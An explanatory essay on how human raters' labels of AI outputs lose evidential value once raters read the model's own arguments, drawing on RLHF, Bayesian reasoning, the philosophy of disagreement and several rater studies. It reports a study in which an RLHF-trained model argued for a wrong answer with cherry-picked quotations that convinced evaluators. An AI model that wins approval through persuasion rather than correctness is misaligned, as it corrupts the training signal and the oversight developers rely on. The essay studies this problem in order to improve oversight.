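# Human labels given after reading the model's own arguments

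## What raters see before they give a label

Developers of AI models pay people to judge what the models write, and also collect judgements from ordinary users. A rater reads an output and records a judgement, called a label, such as that an answer is right, that one reply is better than another, or that a response deserves four points out of five. Developers use labels to train and test models, as a substitute for knowing whether the output was good, which is harder to establish.

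### From a label to a training signal

The best-known way of training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show raters several replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies raters prefer. Then the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. No person needs to read the replies in that last step, which makes RLHF affordable and also means that any habits that shaped the raters' choices affect the score of every later output.

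The reward model gives each reply a single score. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted odds that raters will prefer one reply to another depend only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores predict even odds, and a one-point gap predicts that raters will pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted odds fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the choices as noisy, partial observations of a hidden scale of quality. The fitting itself does not check that scale against the truth. Lambert points out that the "chosen" reply in such data is often only better than the alternative, not correct, and that sometimes every reply shown is wrong.

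Human labels are no longer the only source of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward the model for passing the check, and AI raters now do much of the remaining rating. But according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still have to write the correct answers for benchmarks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas where reward still depends largely on human experts, AI ratings or both. Nobody can quickly check the work in such areas, so raters have more reason to rely on how well the model defends it.

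Testing uses many of the same screens as training. On Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models, and choose the better one or a tie. ChatGPT has shown its users pairs of replies in the same way, and Lambert notes that whether such votes train future models or only compare existing ones depends on the application. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. A problem in how people label can therefore damage both the model and the test that should reveal the damage.

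### One question, two raters

Much of what a rater reads is the model's case for its own answer. We call any such text an "argument", whether it is an explanation, a chain of reasoning, a selection of quotations or a reply in conversation. The "verdict" is the answer or rating alone. A label is "blind" if the rater judges the item before seeing the model's argument on it, and "exposed" if the rater has already read the argument.

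*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains several thousand multiple-choice questions on texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly fiction and much of that science fiction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reused the questions in a training experiment, keeping only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one as options. A language model picked one and argued for it. One question is whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in the story, are robots or an alien race. The right answer is robots, but the model chose the alien race.

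Suppose a first rater receives the story, the question and the two options, but nothing from the model. She reads the story, perhaps rereads a passage or two, and chooses an option. Her label is blind. It may well be wrong, but the model's arguments can't have caused the mistake.

A second rater receives all of that plus the model's answer and argument. Wen and colleagues give him three minutes, which is less than most of these stories take to read, and he marks his view on a five-step scale from certainty about one option to certainty about the other. He earns $3 if he is right and half that if he is wrong, so he has a reason to try. The argument he reads is that the text clearly establishes the Belphins as aliens from another solar system, with quotations as support. The evaluators judged that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". Wen and colleagues describe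 the quotations as cherry-picked. An accurate quotation can still mislead in a text of that length, because the lines that settle the matter may be several pages away.

Reading the model's argument before labeling can also help a rater. If the model had chosen robots and quoted the decisive lines, the second rater could have used the same three minutes much better. An argument informs the rater but also pushes them toward its conclusion, and a rater in a hurry cannot easily take in the information without being swayed. How much the second rater's label adds to the model's verdict depends on how independent the two are, and independence here needs a formal definition.

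Checking which rater was right requires a gold label, which is the best available record of the correct answer and comes from a more reliable process than the one under test. For the story questions, Pang and colleagues took a majority vote among the person who wrote the question and three to five people who had read the whole text without a time limit. They discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous, and kept 6,737 of 7,620. Gold labels can still be wrong. When three new readers per question answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time.

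Wen and colleagues distinguish between the correctness developers want to reward in RLHF, the human ratings they collect, and the reward model's imitation of those ratings, which they actually optimise. Gold labels belong to the first category. Careful experts without a time limit can establish correctness, but they are too expensive for large-scale training, so developers collect ratings from individual people under time pressure. An argument that sways a hurried rater affects the rating and, through it, the reward model.

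"Blind" describes only what the rater had not seen, so a blind label can still be wrong. Pang and colleagues also had five people answer each question in 45 seconds, with the text in view for 40 of those seconds. All of these labels were blind, yet most of the five people were wrong on about half of the questions in the final set. "Blind" also doesn't mean here, as it often does elsewhere, that the rater is unaware of who produced the text. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did not know which version of the model had written the argument, but their labels were still exposed because they had read it.

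Some labels count as blind because the rater reads no argument from the model, but the model can still influence them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared annotators who tagged short quotations on their own with annotators who saw a list of tags suggested by a language model. The second group saw the model's verdicts without arguments for them. Wen and colleagues gave student programmers ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and let them run their own tests. The program came with no text defending it, but a program can look better than it is.

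The Belphin item raises two questions about labels given after the rater reads the model's argument. The first is whether reading the argument leads raters to reward persuasiveness over correctness, so that a model gains by arguing well for whatever answer it gave. The second is whether the order of labelling can prevent this. Raters could judge before they see the argument, or they could record a first judgement, read the argument, and then have the option to revise.

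### Where the argument sits in the task

Changing the order only works if raters have something to judge before they see the argument. Labelling tasks differ in this respect and fall into three cases.

In the first case the argument accompanies an answer and could be removed. Strike out everything the model wrote about the Belphins and the question is still there, as answerable as it was before. Fact-checking is the clearest example from real labelling work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked raters whether single sentences from the responses of Gemini, Google's model, were factually accurate, and scored the ratings against gold labels for 1,918 sentences. Some raters did their own research online. Others had an AI assistant that split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating with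 a level of confidence. Because these are separate pieces of text, Jain and colleagues could show some and withhold others, and they ran ten such versions. The quotations count as argument, since the model selected them. A plain list of search results comes close to the line but makes no case by itself. (The assistant here argues for its own verdict on another model's sentence. The rater's position is much the same as with the story.)

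Experiments on AI oversight often have this structure too. Elasky and colleagues compare a judge that sees a problem and a proposed answer with a judge that also reads the answering model's defence of that answer, an arrangement they call open consultancy. The judges are language models, so the results do not carry over directly to people, but the comparison isolates the effect of the argument.

Raters sometimes find it hard to judge an answer without seeing an argument for it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for a correct and an incorrect option, then showed these to readers who had not read the full text. Without the arguments, such a reader can still choose an option, but the choice won't be well informed. Removing the arguments does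 little harm when raters have the evidence and the time to use it. Otherwise, a label given without the arguments may be little better than a guess.

In the second case, raters judge the argument itself. A user asks for advice, an essay or an explanation of why a proof works, and the reply consists of reasons. Labels of this sort can come from most of the everyday interfaces Lambert describes, such as a choice between two replies, a thumbs up or down, or a score from one to five. His sample scale reserves the top mark for a reply that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", which combines truth and presentation in one number. Raters who compare two replies sometimes use a scale with five or eight steps, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other, but the early RLHF work that used eight steps reduced the answer to a binary choice before training the reward model. Nobody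 can tell from that choice how much of the preference was for the content and how much for the presentation.

When a reply is itself an argument, raters can't label the whole reply without reading the argument. A developer can instead change the question. A rater can decide which option is correct without relying on the model's reasoning, but has to consider that reasoning to decide which reply is better, even if the text shown is the same for both questions. If a reply ends in a definite conclusion, raters can therefore label the conclusion separately, without the reasoning. Many replies have no such conclusion. An essay, for example, can be more or less fair to the evidence without containing any one sentence that a rater could mark right or wrong.

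In the third case the rater talks with the model. Lambert reproduces an early Anthropic interface from 2022 in which the labeller carries on a conversation and chooses between two possible replies. When labellers choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they preferred, so each choice affects what they read next. Visitors to Arena also write their own prompts. Adversarial testing, in which workers try to get harmful or mistaken output from a model, usually has to be a conversation too, because the tester adapts to what the model has just written.

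In a conversation, an experimenter can't hold back the model's argument until later, because the argument isn't fixed in advance. The model responds to the rater's doubts, and may answer the very objection that would have led to a different label. The rater can record an answer first if the question was fixed before the conversation, but if it came up along the way, the rater has usually read a good deal from the model already. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the replies. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with views they have stated. Splitting the two jobs would address that worry, but Lambert considers it impractical for conversations of several turns, which have to continue in real time. A second person, whom the model had not been agreeing with,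 could rate the finished transcript instead, but would still read the model's arguments before giving a label.

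## When a label counts as independent evidence

A label can be independent of the model in two ways, which are easy to run together.

### Independent causes and independent errors

A label is causally independent of the model's argument if the argument had no effect on it, meaning the rater would have given the same label if the model had argued differently, argued for the other option, or made no argument. Blind labels are independent by design because raters give them without seeing the argument.

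A rater and a model are statistically independent, given the truth, if knowing whether the model got an item right doesn't help predict whether the rater did. On two-option questions, such as the one about the Belphins, this means the rater is right as often on items the model gets wrong as on items it gets right.

A rater can make the same mistakes as a model without having read its arguments, and can also read the arguments without sharing the model's mistakes. To illustrate the first case with invented numbers, suppose that half the questions about a set of stories are easy, and the other half turn on a misleading early passage. A model and a rater who hasn't seen its arguments each answer 90% of the easy questions correctly and 50% of the hard ones, so each is right 70% of the time. Because the same passages mislead both, their mistakes are concentrated in the hard half, and they are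 both wrong on 13% of the questions, compared with 9% if their errors were unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 80% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were unrelated.

Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, similarly distinguish a report that influences a second report from two reports that merely share information or a background. Raters and language models plausibly share much of their background, since the models learn from what people write, and blind labelling does not reduce that overlap.

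Now suppose that the rater skims, and is right on 70% of questions. The model's argument mentions the page where the matter comes up. She turns to the page, reads the whole scene and makes up her own mind, and is now right on 90% of questions, whichever option the model argued for. The argument changed many of her labels, so they are no longer causally independent of it. But her remaining mistakes are no more common where the model is wrong than where it is right, so statistical independence survives. (A long, dull argument that tired her equally on every item would also leave her errors independent of the model's. It would just give her more of them.)

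### What an approval is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on what the developer learns from an approval. Take the odds that the answer is correct before anyone labels it, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

P(approve | correct) / P(approve | wrong)

The numerator is the probability that the rater approves a correct answer, and the denominator is the probability that she approves a wrong one, which is her false positive rate. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The table applies the rule to three raters, starting from even odds. The approval rates are again invented.

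| Rater | Approves correct answers | Approves wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Belief after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Shown a strong argument she cannot check | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| Shown an argument she can check | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the rater's approval moves even odds only to 1.29 to 1, a probability of 0.56, so it gives the developer very little information. The argument makes her less accurate only on wrong answers, where it raises the false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.70. She approves more of the correct answers than the blind rater does, so anyone who looked only at those would conclude that the argument had helped her. Her rejections are still useful because they lower the probability to 0.25, slightly below the 0.30 that follows a blind rejection, but she rejects only one answer in five.

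The rater in the third row has also lost statistical independence. She judges 95% of the correct answers correctly but only 80% of the wrong ones, so she is more likely to make a mistake when the model has made one. The ratio for her approval is still roughly twice the blind rater's. Reading the model's arguments can therefore make a label more or less informative, and a label can lose its independence without becoming less accurate. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two rows real raters resemble.

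In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) model an algorithm that narrows a set of options to a shortlist and a person who picks from it. Both rank the options with random error, and a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. If the person's ranking is independent of the algorithm's, the two together can find the best option more often than either could alone. They always do when they are equally accurate and the shortlist has two options. Even a more accurate party can sometimes gain from a less accurate partner. When the algorithm's ranking pulls the person's ranking towards it, the result reverses, and the joint system always performs strictly worse. This model is much closer to the second row of the table than to the third, because the person sees the algorithm's ranking but no arguments for it that they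 could check.

### Counting one witness twice

Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain kind of question, so the odds that its verdict is correct are 4 to 1. If a blind rater with the rates in the table agrees, her agreement multiplies those odds by 2.33, to about 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. If she had instead read a strong argument that she couldn't check, the multiplier would be 1.29 and the probability 0.84.

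A developer counts the same evidence twice by treating the model's claim and the agreement of a rater it convinced as independent evidence. In this example, that means using the blind rater's ratio for an exposed rater and reporting a probability of 0.90 when the evidence supports 0.84. If the argument convinced everyone who read it, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 0.80. The ratio for an exposed label has to come from raters who had read comparable arguments.

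Strittmatter and colleagues tested 80 people on this problem using a second medical opinion. One doctor examines a patient and reports a malignant tumour. A second doctor reports the same, either after reading the first report or without knowing about it, depending on the version. A matching criminal case had two forensic investigators. One of the two experts was a senior who errs once in 20 cases, with a likelihood ratio of 19, and the other was a novice who errs once in five, with a ratio of 4. The tumour had a prior probability of 10%. Two independent reports raise that to 89%. If the novice had copied the senior, the probability would be 68%, the same as with the senior's report alone.

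Strittmatter and colleagues use a Bayesian network in which arrows run from the truth to each report. If the second expert has read the first report, an extra arrow runs from the first report to the second, and the second report loses some of its weight as evidence. The loss should be largest when a novice reads a senior's report, since the novice has more reason to defer. A senior's report loses little weight if the senior has read a novice's. If the same holds for raters, a label from a rater who has read the model's arguments loses the most weight where the model is much more capable than the rater.

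The participants noticed the dependence but hardly adjusted their estimates for it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 when the second expert had read it and at 11 when he had not. But their final probability estimates averaged 84 and 87, and the difference was not significant. This result calls for some caution, because people who perceived more dependence did update slightly less, and the study had no condition with two equally reliable experts. In the earlier experiments by Pilditch and colleagues that the study builds on, people favoured independent reports when the sources were equally reliable, but largely stopped doing so when they were not.

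Readers make a similar mistake when many people repeat one source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people short news articles, four predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. Compared with a control group that read one article on each side, readers were 15 points more confident in the improvement, on a 100-point scale, when the four favourable articles each cited a different expert, and 13 points more confident when all four cited the same expert. The readers could generally identify which experts the articles cited. In another experiment, about half the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable, but even their confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of consensus.

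People can distinguish repeated evidence from independent evidence. When the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a school, readers were 23 points more confident than the control group if the four favourable articles relied on separate witnesses, but only 4 points more confident if all four relied on the same witness. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion of consensus is strongest for claims that nobody can simply observe, and claims about the quality of a model's answer are often of that kind.

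Adding raters does not solve the problem if they all read the same argument. In the extreme case, an argument convinces either everybody or nobody. Five approvals then carry the same ratio as one, 1.29, and from even odds the answer has a 56% chance of being correct. Treating them as five separate witnesses would raise the ratio to the fifth power and give 78%. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2006) qualifies his advice on weighing many opinions by saying that it matters how independently people reached their conclusions.

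### Judging a source without its own reasoning

All these calculations need an estimate of how reliable somebody is. Philosophers who write about disagreement have proposed a rule for making such estimates, which Christensen calls Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. When you evaluate another person's opinion to decide whether to revise your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own initial opinion. In his example, two friends with equally good records at splitting restaurant bills in their heads get different answers, one $43 each and the other $45. The first friend can't dismiss the second by reasoning that the share is $43, so the other must have made a mistake today.

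Combined with some other premises, the rule leads to the view that people should give way to disagreement from equals:

1. How far I should revise my opinion when someone disagrees depends on how reliable I take that person to be on the question.
2. In judging that reliability, I must leave out the reasoning that led to my opinion.
3. Once I leave it out, I have strong grounds for thinking that the other person is as likely to be right as I am.
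4. So I should give up much of my confidence, and if we were equally sure of opposite answers, I should end up near even odds.

According to Christensen, everyone in the debate accepts the first premise. The dispute is over the second. The third is a factual claim that track records can support.

Once a rater has adopted the model's argument, he should leave that argument out when judging whether the model is reliable. Suppose the second rater concludes that the quotations establish the Belphins as aliens, notes that the model answered "aliens", and infers that the model is reliable on this story. He has used the model's own argument as evidence of its reliability. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes a case with the same structure. Alicia makes a valid deduction about some birthdays and is 99% confident of the result. She then learns that she had taken a drug that makes people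 reach wrong conclusions in 30% of such deductions while feeling clear-headed. She can't recheck the deduction, find that it comes out right, and conclude that the drug didn't affect her. Her confidence should drop to about 70%, even though her deduction was valid.

Christensen gets the 70% by having Alicia think of herself as a measuring device and ask how often a claim is true when someone in her condition feels sure of it. The answer does not depend on whether she got this particular item right. The likelihood ratio gives the same kind of information about a rater.

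The rule still lets people use a lot of information, because Christensen distinguishes using facts about a piece of reasoning from relying on its being correct. If my friend is known to be bad with sevens and the bill contains three of them, I may take that into account. A rater may likewise consider that an argument rests on a few quotations from a long story, or that the model has often been wrong about stories of this type.

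Unlike Alicia and the diners, an exposed rater had formed no opinion of his own before reading the model's arguments. Christensen's final version of the principle covers this case. To apply it, one takes the confidence that the evidence itself would justify, then estimates how likely the claim is to be true given that a relevantly similar person had reached that confidence from such evidence. For labelling, the natural way to estimate this is to check how accurate other raters were on items with gold labels.

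If people ignore the rule, they can use a source's output to prove that the source is reliable. Epistemologists call this bootstrapping, a problem associated with Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen. Elga finds a version of it in disagreement. If I may always give my own view more weight than an equal's, then each time we disagree I can attribute the mistake to her. After enough disagreements, my record will show that she made most of the mistakes, and I can conclude without any outside check that I am the better judge. Elga considers that absurd. McGlynn (2007), reporting on a talk by Elga, says Elga himself presented the argument as a version of bootstrapping.

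An approval rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer measures a model's accuracy with raters like the one in the second row of the table, who read a strong argument that they can't check. A model that is right half the time will win approval for 80% of its answers. One that is always wrong will get 70%, and one that is always right will get 90%. The 80% mostly reflects how persuasive the arguments are, though it looks like a good score. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the figure more precise without removing this bias. The developer could correct for the bias if they knew how often these raters approve wrong answers, but measuring that takes gold labels.

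### Good reasoning as evidence

Critics of Independence think it throws away too much. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers show 68 and 72 degrees, their owners should stop trusting either reading. He denies that this settles how to treat disagreements between people who have reasoned from evidence. In Christensen's account of his objection, two people have the same evidence, which supports a claim to degree 0.2. One reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2, and the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. If both now move to 0.5, their new positions depend only on what each of them believed, and no longer on what the evidence supported.

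Christensen replies that moving towards a peer's opinion is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, but that it doesn't make the resulting belief rational overall, so the person who misread the evidence is still at fault. He also grants that an outsider who can assess the evidence herself and then hears both opinions should end up below 0.5. A developer who reads the story as well as the labels is such an outsider.

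Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, goes further and argues that the principle is false. In his example, you live in a flat where post keeps arriving for a former tenant called Adams. A mail sorter, who knows only about the post, believes that Adams still lives there. You can obviously discount her belief because you know who lives in your flat. But that knowledge is also why you believed that Adams had gone, so Independence forbids you to cite it. You may say that you have more evidence than the sorter but not what it is, which Lord finds bizarre. In another of his cases, which is closer to labelling, a teacher and a student disagree about the conclusion of a set passage. It seems perfectly proper for the teacher to mark the student wrong by pointing to the sentence that settles it.

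Lord claims to have refuted only the attempt to derive the view that people should give way to equals from a principle of this type, not the view itself. He names Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey among others who have attacked that derivation. On Lackey's position, which she calls justificationist, the right response depends on how well justified the original belief was.

Andrew Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives another set of counterexamples. In one that Christensen discusses, a source known to be reliable says that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn then says that Peggy isn't there. It seems fine to disregard Quinn. Christensen accepts this because beliefs formed from that mix of sources are usually accurate. His answer depends on already knowing that the first source is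 reliable. A model's argument can also include reasons for distrusting whatever contradicts it, such as a claim that a website is out of date, but a rater with no separate grounds for trusting the model can't use those reasons in the same way.

A short proof is a good test of both positions. Suppose a model outputs a three-step proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n: n² + n equals n × (n + 1), one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and a product with an even factor is even. The rater checks each step and approves.

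Kelly and Lord are right that she should believe the claim because of the proof, which would support it equally well if a stranger had written it. She doesn't need an opinion about the model's reliability to use the proof, so using it doesn't certify anyone as reliable. Independence restricts only how she assesses reliability. It would be absurd if it also required her to ignore the proof.

The rater's own reliability is still in question, and Christensen's caution applies to it. A well-known trick proof starts from a = b and reaches 2 = 1 by what looks like ordinary algebra, but one step divides by a − b, which is zero. A rater who misses this will feel that she followed every line, just as she did with the sound proof. So that feeling can't show that she is good at checking proofs, though her record on proofs with known faults can. Asking her how sure she is may not help much either. Christensen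 describes a man whose loathing for his president may distort both his view of the president's honesty and his view of how fairly he can judge it, and admits that he doesn't know exactly how a theory should handle such cases. A persuasive argument could likewise distort both a rater's judgment and her view of how reliable that judgment is.

She could go through the proof again. Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean one episode of reasoning or the type of reasoning. If it means the episode, Independence allows her to count a fresh check as new evidence. If it means the type, the check is more of what she had to set aside. For labels, statistical independence is a more useful guide. A second check will catch a careless slip, because she is unlikely to make it twice in the same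 place. But if she doesn't know that dividing by zero is illegitimate, she will make the same mistake every time.

A developer who hasn't read the proof and has only her approval is more like someone reading a thermometer. With the rates in the third row of the table, her approval raises the developer's confidence in the proof from 0.5 to 0.83, however simple the steps were. To be more certain, the developer has to check the proof or find better checkers.

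A proof is useful to a rater because a false claim has no valid proof, so any proof a model gives for a false claim must have a fault somewhere in its steps. Cherry-picked quotations, like those about the Belphins, can all be accurate even when the claim they support is false. An argument counts as checkable, in the sense of the third row, only if a wrong answer would leave a fault that this rater can find in the time she has.

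## How far a model's argument moves a rater's judgement

Experiments can measure how often real raters find such faults, provided the results are reported separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. An average over both can hide a large effect. Suppose raters label 70% of items correctly on their own, whether or not the model is right. After reading its arguments, they label 90% correctly where it is right and 50% where it is wrong. If the model is right half the time, their average accuracy is still 70%, but the likelihood ratio for their approval has fallen from 2.33 to 1.8. Researchers call it over-reliance when people do worse with a model's help than without it on items the model gets wrong.

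### Fact-checking with and without the assistant's reasoning

The most detailed evidence from a realistic labelling task comes from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written. On its own, it matched the gold labels on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided human raters, so people had little to add on most sentences. To find the exceptions, the researchers sampled the assistant's answer 50 times per sentence and used the agreement among the samples as its confidence. The confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, and the assistant was right on only 60.5% of those.

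Unaided people did better than that. When Jain and colleagues used a majority vote of human raters on these 280 sentences and kept the assistant's ratings for the rest, accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%. A developer therefore has good reason to send such sentences to people, but they are also the ones on which the assistant is most likely to argue for a wrong verdict.

Ten separate groups, each with about 72 raters, worked on the low-confidence sentences. One group had no assistant. Another saw only the assistant's search queries and results, and another saw those plus the quotations. Other groups got various combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, and one got only the overall verdict. One more group saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. Raters with an assistant all read several warnings that it could be misleading.

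Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3% of the sentences, against 67.3% for raters without help. (A caption in the paper puts the unaided figure at 69.3%, but 67.3% is the figure in the statistical tests and the one that fits the breakdown below.) No other version improved significantly on working alone. Judging by the averages, the reasoning and verdicts were simply useless. The breakdown looks quite different:

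| What the raters saw | Correct where the assistant was right | Correct where the assistant was wrong | Likelihood ratio for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 1.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 2.20 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | about 1.6 |

The ratios come from the accuracy figures, and the 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. They are based on the assumption that a rater who was wrong where the assistant was wrong had agreed with it. This is nearly true, because Jain and colleagues reduced all ratings to "accurate" or "inaccurate", but they also counted raters who couldn't decide as wrong, and those raters hadn't agreed with the assistant.

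Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points where the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. The drop was highly significant. Before anyone labels one of these sentences, the chance that the assistant has rated it correctly is 60.5%. If an unaided rater agrees with the assistant, that chance rises to 74%. It rises only to about 70% if the rater who agrees has read the assistant's full case, and to 77% if they have seen just the search results and quotations.

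A rater's disagreement with the assistant's verdict is more informative when the rater has read the assistant's full case. The verdict then has about a 32% chance of being right, compared with 42% when an unaided rater disagrees. Showing raters only the quotations lowers the chance almost as much, to 33%, without making their agreement less informative.

People who read the full case most resemble the invented rater in the earlier table who has a strong argument she can't check, though the effect on them was milder. The quotations made people slightly more like the rater with a checkable argument. The gain where the assistant was wrong, from 61.5% to 64.0%, was too small to be significant, so we can safely claim only that the quotations did no detectable harm there. Jain and colleagues suggest that search results and quotations may remain useful, and even correct, when the assistant draws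 the wrong conclusion from them. A program checked that every quotation came from the web page, and raters could follow the links. These raters spent longer on each sentence than unaided raters, perhaps because they followed the links.

Raters paid for accuracy were still misled by the assistant's mistakes. In further experiments, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. This bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

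### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later ran more experiments with the same pool of raters. Without help, the raters now got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest assistance, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

The more accurate a rater is, the more accuracy they lose by deferring to a verdict that is right only 60.5% of the time. Someone who adopted the assistant's verdict on 30% of the sentences, and judged the rest with 74.1% accuracy, would be right about 70% of the time overall. The raters' actual behavior was surely more complicated, since the assistant's material can also lead people to correct answers they would have missed.

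The three waves are not a controlled test of the effect of practice, because raters could take part in more than one version, some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the less able ones may have dropped out. The comparison between aided and unaided raters in the last wave is sounder, because those experiments ran side by side. It gives developers a reason not to rely on a pilot study with newcomers, since help that is harmless or useful in the first week can make the same people's labels worse once they know the work.

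### Questioning the model before answering

A rater who can talk to the model can question its argument, which a fixed explanation doesn't allow. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people do this. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few people know much about any of these subjects. For every participant, the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

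Participants first chose an answer and stated how probable they thought it was. They then questioned the model and could revise both, spending about seven minutes on each question. The instructions suggested ways of catching it out, such as asking for specific facts first or presenting each option separately as a true-or-false question. The model was an OpenAI system from 2023. (The paper names GPT-3.5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.)

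On average, the probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. The conversations helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but moved them towards both. A typical participant's odds on the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Participants' final accuracy was 0.71, lower than the 0.75 they would have scored by copying the model every time.

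Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the correct answer although the model's answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, so they answered only 37.5% of these questions correctly. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they answered about 82% correctly where the model was right. The likelihood ratio for their agreement with the model is therefore roughly 1.3, almost the same as for the invented rater who can't check the argument.

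These people's initial agreement with the model carried little information compared with the fact-checkers'. Their first answers were right only 55% of the time. If they were equally accurate on both kinds of question, their initial agreement would have had a ratio of about 1.2. Questioning the model made their answers a good deal more accurate without making their agreement much more informative, because most of the added accuracy came from the model itself.

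Even the success in the 72 conversations was partly luck. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct option, although it had given a different answer beforehand. In 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. These participants did scrutinise what the model said, but their success depended on it contradicting itself or revealing facts that counted against its answer.

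Half of the participants read two short arguments from the model before the conversation, one for each option. Their odds on the model's answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other participants. They were more accurate where the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory, and no less accurate where it was right. Overall accuracy was 0.73 with the two arguments and 0.69 without, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. Their probabilities were worse by the Brier score, a standard measure. The model was right three times out of four, so trusting it heavily usually led to the correct answer.

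The design can't separate the effect of the model's answer from the effect of its argument. Participants got both together, often in the same message, and no group saw the answer alone. Some of the rise from 0.53 to 0.81 must come from learning what a usually reliable system had answered.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people using a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and taking the model's word when you don't. That strategy can produce high accuracy, but a developer learns nothing from the rater's agreement on questions where the rater takes the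 model's word.

### Searching the web after reading the answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions of the same kind over several weeks. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Participants stated a probability before seeing any help, a second after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and a third after researching online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens.

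Participants were more confident in the model's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Confidence rose both among the first 67 participants, who earned a flat fee per question, and among the other 39, who could also earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who verifies a few of the model's claims may take this as support for its conclusion.

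Another possible explanation is that, on the questions GPT-4 failed, easily found web pages support the wrong answer, so a person who had never seen GPT-4's answer would also have moved toward the wrong one. The person and the model would then share an error that the argument did not cause. The study shows that 20 minutes of research didn't undo the model's influence, but it doesn't show how much of the final error came from that influence.

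Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they might research to check its answer. Experts judged only about 40% of these questions likely to help. Final accuracy was 0.73 with the list and 0.74 without it.

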